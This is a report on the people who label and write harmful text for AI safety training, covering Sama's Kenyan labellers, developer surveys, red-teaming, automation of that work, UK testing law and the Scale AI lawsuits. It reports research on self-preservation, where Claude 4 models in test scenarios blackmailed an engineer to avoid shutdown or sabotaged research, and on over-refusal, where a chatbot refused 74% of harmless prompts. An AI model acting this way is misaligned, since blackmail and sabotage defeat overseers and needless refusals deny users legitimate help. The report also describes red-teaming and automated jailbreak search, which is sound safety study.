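Sama said its leaders had not known about the psychological effects. In his later profile *Mophat Okinyi*, Billy Perrigo, who wrote the original TIME article, reported that Sama told him nobody had raised claims of mental health problems or family breakdown while the workers were employed there. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the workers were well, because Okinyi had hidden the cause of his distress even from his wife, and people who depended on the extra pay had a reason not to complain.

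The workers describe similar symptoms, and the payslips support much of what they say about their wages. But the testimony comes from few people. Okinyi appears in most of the reports, and TIME's anonymous witnesses may include workers who later gave their names. None of these reports includes a clinical assessment, so the effects of the texts are hard to separate from those of low pay, long shifts and the pandemic.

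Mathenge, one of the workers, said he and his colleagues were "very proud" of making ChatGPT safer. Okinyi, another worker, was proud too but wondered whether his contribution had been worth what he received in return.

### Why the contract ended early

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. A billing document that TIME reviewed listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

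Sama said that its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI asked for it only after the work had begun. Sama then ended the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. It said that it did not open the files once it realised what Sama had tried to collect, so it could not confirm what they showed.

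The workers heard other explanations. One said managers told them Sama no longer wanted to expose its employees to such content. Four said managers blamed a TIME investigation, published on 14 February, into Sama's work moderating posts for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. TechTarget's *Sama responds to AI data labeling criticism* reports that she later said the work had gone "beyond the boundaries" of what Sama was comfortable doing.

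All of these reasons may have played a part. The workers' distress alone probably doesn't explain why Sama stopped when it did, because the text labelling had already gone on for about three months.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before its contract was due to end. The workers no longer had to read the texts, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. They had told managers that the work was how they provided for their families.

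### The developers' own surveys

Developers have reported much milder effects, although not always. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a study at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in which 49 contractors rated text for toxicity. Each contractor read the beginning of a passage and a model's continuation, then judged whether the continuation made the passage more toxic. The team deliberately added continuations that an automated tool had scored as toxic, so the raters saw more abuse than they would have in a random sample.

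These contractors had many of the freedoms that Sama's workers said they lacked. DeepMind paid them for their time rather than for each item. They could decide how long to spend on the task, alternate it with harmless work or opt out, as some did. Yet in 62.3% of cases, they reported that the task was worse for their well-being than similar tasks.

DeepMind got a very different result a year later when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Raters talked with Sparrow, and some tried to make it break particular rules. Only 13 of 209 raters, about 6%, said the work affected them worse than similar tasks did.

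Anthropic's 2022 red-team study gives the most cheerful account. Ganguli and colleagues say that people enjoyed attacking the chatbot and did not have significant negative emotions. But the detailed figures come from a different job, in which workers reviewed transcripts of attacks that had already taken place. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses, rating how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"):

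| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Nervous | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

The low averages suggest that most reviewers coped well, but a few may not have. An average of 0.31 for "upset" could mean that 15 of the 49 responses were 1 and the rest were 0, or that three were the maximum, three were 1 and the rest were 0. The paper reports no comparable figures for the 324 people who wrote the attacks, so its claim about them rests on surveys and informal feedback that readers can't examine.

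### Why the answers differ so much

The results differ partly because the two companies asked different questions. DeepMind asked people to compare the work with similar tasks. Someone who found an hour of insults slightly more unpleasant than an hour of ordinary sentences could honestly say the effect was worse without being traumatised. Anthropic asked how strongly people felt each emotion, so the same person might have given a 0 or a 1 for "upset". DeepMind's 62.3% figure therefore doesn't measure the rate of psychological injury, and it contradicts Anthropic's results less than it seems to.

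The tasks also differed. DeepMind's toxicity raters read passages that researchers had chosen partly because they were abusive. Sparrow's raters talked to a chatbot that was often harmless, and some of the rules they tried to make it break were fairly mundane, such as a ban on pretending to be human. Sama's workers read passages that OpenAI had collected because they might be violent, hateful or sexually abusive.

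Anthropic let its attack writers choose their own subjects and told them to stay within their personal tolerance for risk. Someone who had been abused as a child could avoid that subject and write about shoplifting. Workers on Sama's sexual content team didn't have that choice, because their job was to label sexual material.

Length of exposure is probably just as important. About 50 people wrote around 80% of Anthropic's 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each. The company found that workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so the average person in this group spent at most about 62 hours on them. A Sama worker would pass that total during the seventh nine-hour shift, and the project lasted for months.

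If developers survey only the people who are still working, they will tend to miss anyone who left because of the distress. On Anthropic's project, most of the 324 attack writers contributed little, and some may have stopped because they disliked the subject. Those who continued were probably the ones who minded least. Sama's workers had a strong financial reason to stay, so more of the people who found the work unbearable may have kept doing it.

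Workers' answers also depend on who asks. Anthropic sent its survey through a Slack channel where workers talked to the researchers who gave them their tasks. One reviewer commented, "Happy to do more of these". This may have been sincere, but a freelancer might also write it to get more work. Journalists' accounts are skewed the other way, because journalists look for people with a serious complaint, and those who found the job dull or tolerable have less reason to come forward.

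Working conditions can also cause harm. Hao met Winnie, a Kenyan who worked for Remotasks, one of Scale AI's platforms, on material that was not necessarily traumatic. Scientific American quotes Hao's account of Winnie waiting months for a task, then working 22 hours straight to earn what she could for her children. A survey about disturbing content alone would miss this strain.

### Clinical evidence from other jobs

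There is more research on social media moderators, who decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. The closest comparison is with people who moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi. The Guardian reported in *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD* (2024) that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of them and diagnosed them all with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its symptoms include flashbacks, avoidance and constant alertness. He judged the symptoms severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the moderators had left the job.

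Kanyanya is a doctor who examined the moderators himself, so his findings are stronger evidence of illness than interviews with journalists. But they don't show how common the illness is among moderators. All 144 had volunteered for assessment as part of a legal claim against Facebook's owner and Sama, and moderators who felt well had little reason to join it. There was also no comparison group, such as call-centre staff in Nairobi on similar pay.

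Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) tried to reach a broader group of moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. They used questionnaires to measure distress and secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. More than a quarter of the moderators they surveyed had moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress and secondary trauma were higher among those who saw disturbing content more often.

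This relationship comes from comparing moderators with one another, not just with people in other jobs, which makes it more likely that the content itself does some of the damage. However, the researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't measure how moderators had felt before they took the job. Moderators who were already distressed might also remember seeing more disturbing material.

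The link was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues or received feedback about the importance of their role. Sama's workers had little chance of such feedback. According to The Wall Street Journal, they didn't know at first that they were working for OpenAI, and learned what they had helped build only when ChatGPT came out months later.

Journalists who check violent footage from the public provide another comparison. Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014), in *Witnessing images of extreme violence*, gave standard questionnaires to 116 of them in three international newsrooms. Those who saw violent images every day had more symptoms of PTSD, depression and anxiety than those who saw them less often. The time they spent on the images in each shift mattered much less and predicted only intrusive memories. If the same is true of labelling, a worker may be worse off reading abusive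 text for a short time every day than for longer on one day a week.

### Is text less harmful than images?

All of this research on moderators and journalists involves pictures or video, whereas the Kenyan labellers read text. Text is probably easier to bear, since the reader doesn't see or hear a real victim, and some of the passages were fiction or generated by a model. People who label text for OpenAI may therefore not have the same rate of PTSD as people who watch killings on Facebook.

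But text can be disturbing in its own way. Okinyi said that what he read "becomes very graphic in your mind". A moderator can often classify a violent picture at a glance, but a labeller has to read a long passage closely enough to work out who is doing what to whom, and whether they consented. The labeller may also not know whether the events are invented. The Wall Street Journal reports that nobody told the workers where the passages came from.

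Psychiatrists have long accepted that people can develop PTSD from hearing or reading about traumatic events. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American guide to diagnosis, allows the diagnosis in people who are repeatedly exposed to disturbing details of such events, such as a police officer who keeps hearing the details of child abuse cases. It excludes exposure through electronic media or pictures unless the exposure is part of someone's work.

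Labelling true accounts of rape or murder could fit that description, but it is less clear whether labelling invented ones could, because the definition assumes that a traumatic event took place. This distinction may matter more for diagnosis than for how much workers suffer, since Kairu's nightmares would be just as real if he had been reading fiction.

The research on images makes the labellers' accounts more plausible and suggests that the risk rises with repeated exposure. To measure the risk from text, researchers would have to assess labellers before and after a project and compare them with people who labelled harmless text at the same pay and pace.

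### Writing as the abuser

Writing harmful prompts poses a further problem because red teamers often have to write in the first person as someone cruel or dangerous, whereas labellers read what someone else has written. To test whether a chatbot would help a man control his wife, for example, the tester writes as that man.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that playing a malicious user can cause different psychological harms from only viewing disturbing material. They compare red teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, all of whom may have to stay close to violence or distress to do their jobs well. Unlike an actor playing a murderer, who has a script and an audience who know it is a performance, a red teamer makes up the words alone, and the chatbot responds as if they were sincere.

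The way developers measure success may make this worse. Anthropic's attack writers rated how well they had made the chatbot misbehave, so a more harmful answer counted as a better result. A tester who gets a chatbot to encourage suicide has to read the answer, knowing that their own words produced it. Some may well feel guilty, even though they are helping to fix the fault.

Pendse and colleagues base their argument largely on these comparisons with other professions rather than on a count of red teamers who become ill. Such comparisons can explain how the work could cause harm, but not how often it does. Anthropic's experience suggests that playing a bad actor doesn't harm everyone, and many people probably enjoy outwitting a chatbot the way they enjoy solving a puzzle or playing a villain in a game.

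Sustained role-play can be hard even when the character isn't an abuser. In a 404 Media podcast, a journalist describes meeting Michael, a Kenyan data worker who spent long hours pretending to be AI sex bots. Michael has written about the toll on his mental health and his marriage. Unlike red teamers, who play users trying to make a chatbot misbehave, he played the chatbot, but he too had to stay in character.

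Being able to choose the subject may matter even more for writers than for readers, because writers have to supply the details from imagination or memory. Anthropic's workers could avoid anything that felt too close to their own lives. The workers suing Scale AI say they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide and murder. No published survey compares the two arrangements, so it isn't known how much harm this choice would prevent.

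## Can developers replace these people or avoid the material?

Developers can replace much of this work, but not all of it. Models now write harmful prompts and grade answers in very large numbers, so people don't have to read most of them. Some newer methods teach a chatbot good behaviour using text that is rarely violent or sexual. But people still have to decide what a good answer is and check whether the finished chatbot gives one, which means reading some of the worst material.

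### Models that write prompts and grade answers

In Anthropic's 2022 red-team experiment, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two answers at every turn. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave this job to a model, along with 16 written principles they called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, usually badly. It then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time according to one of the principles. For example, when a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer recommends an app and the revision advises against invading the neighbour's privacy. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revised answers.

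In the second stage, the resulting chatbot writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one. Developers use these choices to train the preference model for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic divided the work like this:

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra harmful prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
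| Judgments of harmlessness, for training | 0 | 182,831 |
| Judgments of helpfulness, for training | 135,296 | 0 |
| Judgments of harmlessness, for testing | 8,135 | 0 |

By these figures, people wrote about 6% of the harmful prompts. They also didn't have to read the model's first drafts, which were often the most harmful text in the process.

Crowdworkers judged this chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The earlier chatbot's evasiveness probably came partly from the human labels, because workers had rewarded it for dodging sensitive questions. But too much training with the new method made the chatbot preachy, and it began telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

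The testers still did much the same work as the earlier crowdworkers, writing their own side of each conversation and comparing two answers at every step. But they did far less of it, making about one judgment of harmlessness in testing for every 22 that the model made for training.

Developers have since automated more of the process. *Safety for Whom?*, the September 2026 study of political prompts, used a model to write the harmful requests for training. The software divided politics into subtopics and specific aims, and the model then wrote about 40,000 requests in the voices of different kinds of user. The chatbot in training wrote its own refusals, and the WildGuard classifier checked them. About 20% of the prompts produced no acceptable refusal at the first attempt, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%.

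Training on these refusals made the chatbot refuse 85% of harmful political requests, up from 9%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Machine-written harmful prompts, like human-written ones, can evidently cause severe over-refusal.

The team's remedies were also machine-written. One was a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous in 18 different ways. A classifier checked that each request was harmless and that the chatbot had answered it. Adding this set greatly reduced needless refusals. Unsafe answers also fell according to the paper's main text, but they rose according to a figure caption.

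The other remedy was to use the harmless half of the prompt pairs described earlier. In one comparison, this reduced needless refusals of similar prompts from 33% to 4%.

This experiment required almost no new human exposure, but it relied on earlier human work on WildGuard and XSTest. Political persuasion is also much milder than sexual violence. Automation may fail on the material people most need protection from, as it did when Karne's model refused to reword the most sensitive requests.

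Models can also replace some red teamers. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers.

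This is impressive, but Anthropic judged its own result, and the task was narrow. It is easier to tell whether an attack got past a weapons classifier than whether a chatbot gave a good answer to a suicidal teenager. Four years after *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic still recruits people for both kinds of work.

### Teaching principles instead of cases

A developer could avoid much of the material if a chatbot learned general principles from harmless subjects and applied them to harmful ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for this.

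The team wanted to fix a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of the tests. The team tried several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
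|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, given that every training example showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. The team produced the better examples in the third row by adding instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. The examples therefore taught the model both good behaviour and the reasons for it.

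The examples in the last row had little in common with the test. The user faced the dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, and the model only gave advice. Claude wrote all of these conversations. It started from a section of its constitution, invented a situation, drafted an answer and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without the rewrite, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

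A model wrote the examples, which concerned a copyright dispute and were unlikely to upset anyone. If this approach worked equally well for violence and suicide, it could spare people a great deal of distress.

The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In many of the stories, the AI stays calm and sets reasonable limits in difficult everyday conversations. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

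But Anthropic added this training to its existing safety training. The reinforcement learning still consisted mostly of conversations in which the user makes a harmful request or tries a jailbreak. The main tests measured whether an AI acts badly on its own initiative, not how it answers a person in danger. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

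Other evidence suggests that documents about a model's rules can influence what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of rules, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on which rules the documents described. A developer might therefore get more out of each harmful example by teaching the rules first.

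OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AIs that behave badly or well. The documents about bad behavior made the model do worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

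Anthropic's researchers have since been cautious too. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's statement is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which includes an example of the same problem. Training Claude on scenarios close to the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it on the advice conversations improved the audit results much more, but nobody could have known that without the audits. Likewise, a developer who hopes that lessons about copyright disputes will help a chatbot respond to suicidal users has to test it on messages about suicide.

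### Classifiers that read the rules

A conventional safety classifier learns one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples. If the developer changes the rules, people may have to relabel the examples before the developer can retrain the classifier.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the developer gives the model a written policy along with the text to classify. The model then explains its reasoning about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. This approach is especially useful for new kinds of harm, for which there may be too few examples to train a conventional classifier.

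A tool like this could have spared OpenAI's Kenyan labellers much of their work. A model could have labelled the passages first, using a written definition of sexual violence, leaving people to check a sample and decide the doubtful cases.

But a person would still have to judge the doubtful cases. A written policy might not cover the ambiguous story that one of the Kenyan workers asked OpenAI about, and whoever added a rule for it would have to read the story first. If the model handled all the easy passages, the remaining workers would read far fewer passages, but probably more difficult ones.

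OpenAI acknowledges that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the new reasoning models on complex risks. The new models also take more time and computing, which makes them harder to use on every message in a busy chatbot. A developer could instead use a reasoning model to label examples for a faster classifier, although that classifier would inherit the reasoning model's mistakes.

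OpenAI also used labels to make gpt-oss-safeguard. It built the tool on an internal system that it trained by rewarding consistent judgments on labelling tasks. A new policy needs fewer labels partly because of this earlier training. The developer still has to test each policy, particularly on indirectly worded requests, which Karne found conventional classifiers often miss.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

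Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to get fired. If models could do all of this work, AI companies would have little reason to forbid their contractors to use them.

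An internal document told reviewers who check other contractors' work not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. It also told them to look for an overall pattern rather than use software meant to detect AI writing, which is unreliable, and not to tell the contractors what had made them suspicious. Another document mentioned projects with more than ten thousand contractors.

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it hires people for their "expertise and judgement". It said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

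This is good evidence that the companies still want human judgment for some of their training, but not that they need people to write about violence or suicide, because the rule covers many kinds of project. The rule also makes commercial sense, because OpenAI has no reason to pay a contractor for answers it can generate cheaply from its own models. It would also want to know which of its data came from people, since models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text can get worse.

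Human judgment isn't always good, either. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Another, who found no joy in the work, turned to AI for "a little boost" and lost a job for it. A reliable model might well produce better labels than a person who is bored, rushed or hostile.

People are harder to replace as a source of examples of how users really talk. A model asked to write messages from a distressed person would be unlikely to produce a private code like the one a user of Ash invented, or the many other odd ways people hint at what they mean.

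Machine-written prompts can also differ from real ones in basic ways, such as length. The software behind *Safety for Whom?* tended to produce short prompts until the researchers made it aim for a range of lengths. They could correct this because length is easy to measure, but it is much harder to notice that a set of prompts contains no Glasgow slang, or no users who joke about suicide before admitting that they mean it.

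Researchers at Anthropic point out that a fixed set of handwritten test prompts misses rare failures because it is far smaller than the number of messages a chatbot receives. Automated attacks can find such failures, but often with very specific wording that no ordinary user would type. The researchers instead search for plain-language descriptions of whole categories of question that often make a model misbehave. This should find problems that real users are more likely to run into.

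Real conversations are the most direct source of realistic language, and OpenAI already uses them for training and testing. With them, no one has to imagine what a suicidal person might write. But the words may come from someone who really was suicidal, and a contractor often reads them.

### Sexual images of children

Developers generally can't create or keep sexual images of children, even to make their models safer. Scale AI's Outlier projects let prompt writers cover any subject except this one. This subject is therefore the closest thing to a natural test of whether developers need harmful material.

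Until recently, British law made no exception for companies testing whether their own models could produce illegal images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced serious legal risk if they tried. A tester can't know in advance that a model will refuse, and if it complies, the tester may have created an illegal image.

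Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. It lets a government minister, the Secretary of State, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. The testing must aim to find out whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether the tool can be used to create it.

The listed offences include making or possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing a "paedophile manual", creating fake intimate images of adults, and publishing obscene material. Obscene material can be text, so the defence could matter to developers of chatbots as well as image generators.

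The minister has had this power since 29 June 2026, but the Act doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Parliament must approve the regulations, and the minister must then authorise each tester. The regulations may set conditions and fees, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw permission, and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The government expects to authorise technology companies and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, although some campaigners wanted it to go further.

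The defence covers testing, and nothing in the definition extends it to collecting abuse images to train a chatbot. The Act also creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. That offence was not among the parts of the Act that took effect on 29 June.

US federal law also bans sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that look real. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code gives a defence to someone charged with possession who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This wouldn't protect a company that deliberately tried to make a model produce such images. The ban covers only visual material, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answers, although obscenity law may.

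Developers therefore rely on other methods. OpenAI says it filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data and reports users who try to upload it. It uses hash-matching, which reduces each file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, so nobody at the company has to open the file. But hash-matching recognises only material that somebody has already identified, so it can't catch an image a model has just generated.

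For new images, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child protection organisation. It also uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. These tools let developers avoid handling the material themselves, but a smaller number of analysts elsewhere, who have legal permission and, ideally, proper training, still have to look at some of it.

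Developers can also keep adult sexual material out of any training set that includes pictures of children. An image model can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce an abuse image without being trained on one. The illegal scenarios reported during work on OpenAI's adult mode were a related problem. Separating the material is difficult for a general chatbot, which learns about both children and sex from ordinary web text. Separation also offers less protection when users upload their own photographs, as they did with Grok.

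Developers have trained models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material without a lawful collection of such images, which counts against the idea that a model must train on the worst examples of a harm. But they haven't avoided the subject altogether, since the passages Sama's workers labelled included written descriptions of child sexual abuse.

The rule against sexual images of children is unusually easy to write, because nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for one and it can refuse every time. Developers probably need more examples to teach the finer distinctions that requests about violence and suicide require.

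The case for testing on harmful material is much stronger. The British government created the new defence because developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. Without permission to test directly, a developer can check how a model responds to adult sexual requests and, separately, how it depicts children, but can only guess how it would respond to a request that combined the two.

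## What do developers owe the people who produce the data?

Developers owe the people who produce the data a clear warning before they take the job, the freedom to refuse the worst material without losing pay, and medical care that continues after the contract ends. Protecting users can justify asking people to read disturbing text, but not denying them protections that cost little and wouldn't spoil the data.

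The legal obligations are much less clear. Workers have sued companies in California and Kenya, but the main rulings so far concern which companies they can sue and where, not what a company owes people who become ill from the work.

### The case for accepting the cost

The best argument for asking people to do this work has three premises:

1. The data prevents greater harm to a large number of users.
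2. No less harmful source of data would do.
3. The workers agree to the job and receive pay for it.

If all three are true, a developer seems to do nothing wrong by asking a few dozen people to read violent text so that millions can use a safer chatbot. Most people accept a similar trade-off for ambulance crews and police officers who investigate child abuse.

The first premise is true of some data. Models trained without safety examples often help with harmful requests, and a few hundred examples made a large difference in small models. This supports having the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily having workers read every passage in it. If the ten-thousandth passage barely improves a classifier, its benefit may not justify asking anyone to read it. Some of the work also has little to do with safety, such as when a Copilot reviewer picks the more convincing of two sexualised photographs.

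The second premise is weaker than it was in 2021, when OpenAI sent its passages to workers in Kenya. Models can now do much of the writing and sorting, so developers need a better reason to give people the same material today. But people still have to settle doubtful cases and test the finished chatbot.

Another question is whether small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh serious harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. The station can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that it should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what the man is suffering.

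By this reasoning, slightly better answers for millions of people don't outweigh one labeller's nightmares, but preventing a suicide could, because the user would lose far more than the labeller. Scanlon's test therefore gives some support to work on suicide and violence, and almost none to the Copilot edits. A utilitarian, who would add up all the benefits, might accept more of the work but would still object to suffering that a developer could easily prevent.

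### Does agreeing to the work settle the matter?

Unlike the man in the transmitter room, a data worker has accepted a job. That acceptance matters a great deal if the worker knew what the job involved and could have refused it. Someone well paid to write harmful prompts on subjects they chose would have little to complain about.

Many workers had less choice. Copilot reviewers say they received explicit pictures without warning. Someone who discovers this only after starting agreed to a different job, and may already have turned down other work. Even an honest job description can't fully prepare people, because few can predict how they will feel after reading a thousand such passages.

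Scale AI says its workers get a warning and can stop at any time. But stopping can cost them money. Junior labellers at Sama stood to lose a large bonus if they moved to milder work. The prospect of losing money weakens workers' consent but doesn't make it worthless, since people often do unpleasant jobs for the pay.

Contractors also argue that these are good jobs by local standards. Sama marketed itself as a company that gave people from underserved communities a living wage, medical cover and mental health support, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Its workers valued the income.

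The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explains in *Exploitation* (1996) why this reply isn't enough. A deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative if the stronger side takes unfair advantage of the weaker. For a labeller in Nairobi, the fair comparison is with the same job under better conditions, not with unemployment.

Work isn't necessarily unjust because the workers don't share in the profits. Nurses in public hospitals don't either, and few people think this makes their work unjust. But profits make it harder for a developer to say that it can't afford to protect workers. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000. If a weekly session with a therapist had cost $50, sessions for 36 workers over 20 weeks would have cost $36,000, or about 18% of the contracts' value.

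OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. A developer can reasonably pay a contractor to arrange care, but if it chose the material and knew how bad it was, as OpenAI did, it should also check that workers receive that care.

### Which protections work?

The American law firm Epstein Becker & Green, on its blog Workforce Bulletin, advises employers to tell workers what data they will handle, let them opt out of disturbing content, train them to deal with it, and offer medical monitoring and treatment. The firm is writing for employers, so these ideas are not radical. But researchers have tested few of them, and mostly in social media moderation.

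Telling applicants what material they will see before hiring them is probably the cheapest protection developers can offer. A useful notice would list the subjects, the format (text, pictures or video) and roughly how much a worker will see in a week. A warning about "sensitive topics" is too vague for someone who could cope with war reporting but not with child abuse. No published trial seems to have tested whether better notice reduces illness.

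Letting workers opt out of particular topics helps those who misjudged what they could bear. DeepMind's toxicity raters could do this, yet most reported in a survey that the task was worse for them than similar work. The survey can't show how they would have felt without the option. Workers who opt out also need a replacement task at the same rate of pay.

Studies of moderators and journalists suggest that limiting how often people see disturbing material would help, but nobody seems to have tested this on labellers.

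Automatic pre-sorting reduces how much people read. It also makes opting out more practical, since workers can't avoid passages about sexual violence unless those passages have been identified. There is no good evidence on how pre-sorting affects workers' health.

Obscuring images has been tested most directly. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tried two changes with people doing real content reviews. Showing the material in greyscale significantly reduced its emotional impact, but blurring it completely made the work difficult.

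In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested six displays with online workers and found a better way to use blurring. When workers could uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, the emotional impact fell and they remained just as fast and accurate. Both experiments measured how people felt rather than whether they later became ill. Blurring doesn't help much with text, because a labeller can't judge whether a character consented without reading the words.

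Workers need the right kind of clinical care. In a 2002 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Rose and colleagues found that a single debriefing session after a traumatic event did not prevent PTSD. A short chat at the end of a shift may therefore do little good. Trauma-focused therapy is much better supported, but it is mainly for people who already have PTSD.

This suggests that developers should pay for regular checks and refer anyone with symptoms to a qualified clinician. The clinician should be independent of the worker's managers, since workers may hide their symptoms to keep their jobs. Care also has to continue after the contract ends, since the former Facebook moderators in Kenya still had PTSD long after they left. No published trial shows how well such a programme works for people who label chatbot data.

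Higher pay is fair compensation, but it doesn't make a passage less disturbing. A bonus for explicit material can also keep people doing work they want to stop, as it may have done at Sama. One remedy would be to let workers keep the bonus for some months after they switch to milder work, so they could switch when they needed to without an immediate pay cut.

### The lawsuits against Scale AI

On 17 January 2025, six people who had worked on Scale's Outlier platform filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, published by ClassAction.org, summarizes their account of the work. One plaintiff says the work required finding an image to represent a category of sexual crime, then writing questions as someone who wanted to hurt the woman in it. Another says she answered messages from real people who wanted to end their lives.

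The case, Schuster v. Scale AI, also concerns images, videos and prompts about child abuse, suicide and murder. The workers say nobody warned them during hiring how distressing the tasks would be. They say the companies promised access to a therapist but ignored people who asked for one. They also say the companies retaliated against some workers who complained. They report nightmares, insomnia, depression and PTSD.

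Workforce Bulletin adds that some plaintiffs describe hours-long conversations in which a chatbot kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. The workers allege "moral injury", the problems that can follow when people act against their deeply held values. This claim fits people who write in the role of an abuser better than people who only label text. The workers also allege "institutional betrayal", meaning that the companies failed to respond properly to the distress the work caused.

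The workers' legal claims against Scale are negligence and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. To win on negligence, they would have to show that Scale owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused their illness. Causation may be difficult to prove, since some of the exposure took place on other companies' platforms that they used while working for Scale.

The two sides have also disputed whether the claims belong in court or in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. Arbitration usually handles one person's claim at a time, out of public view. Being sent there can therefore matter almost as much as losing the case for workers who want to sue on behalf of thousands of others.

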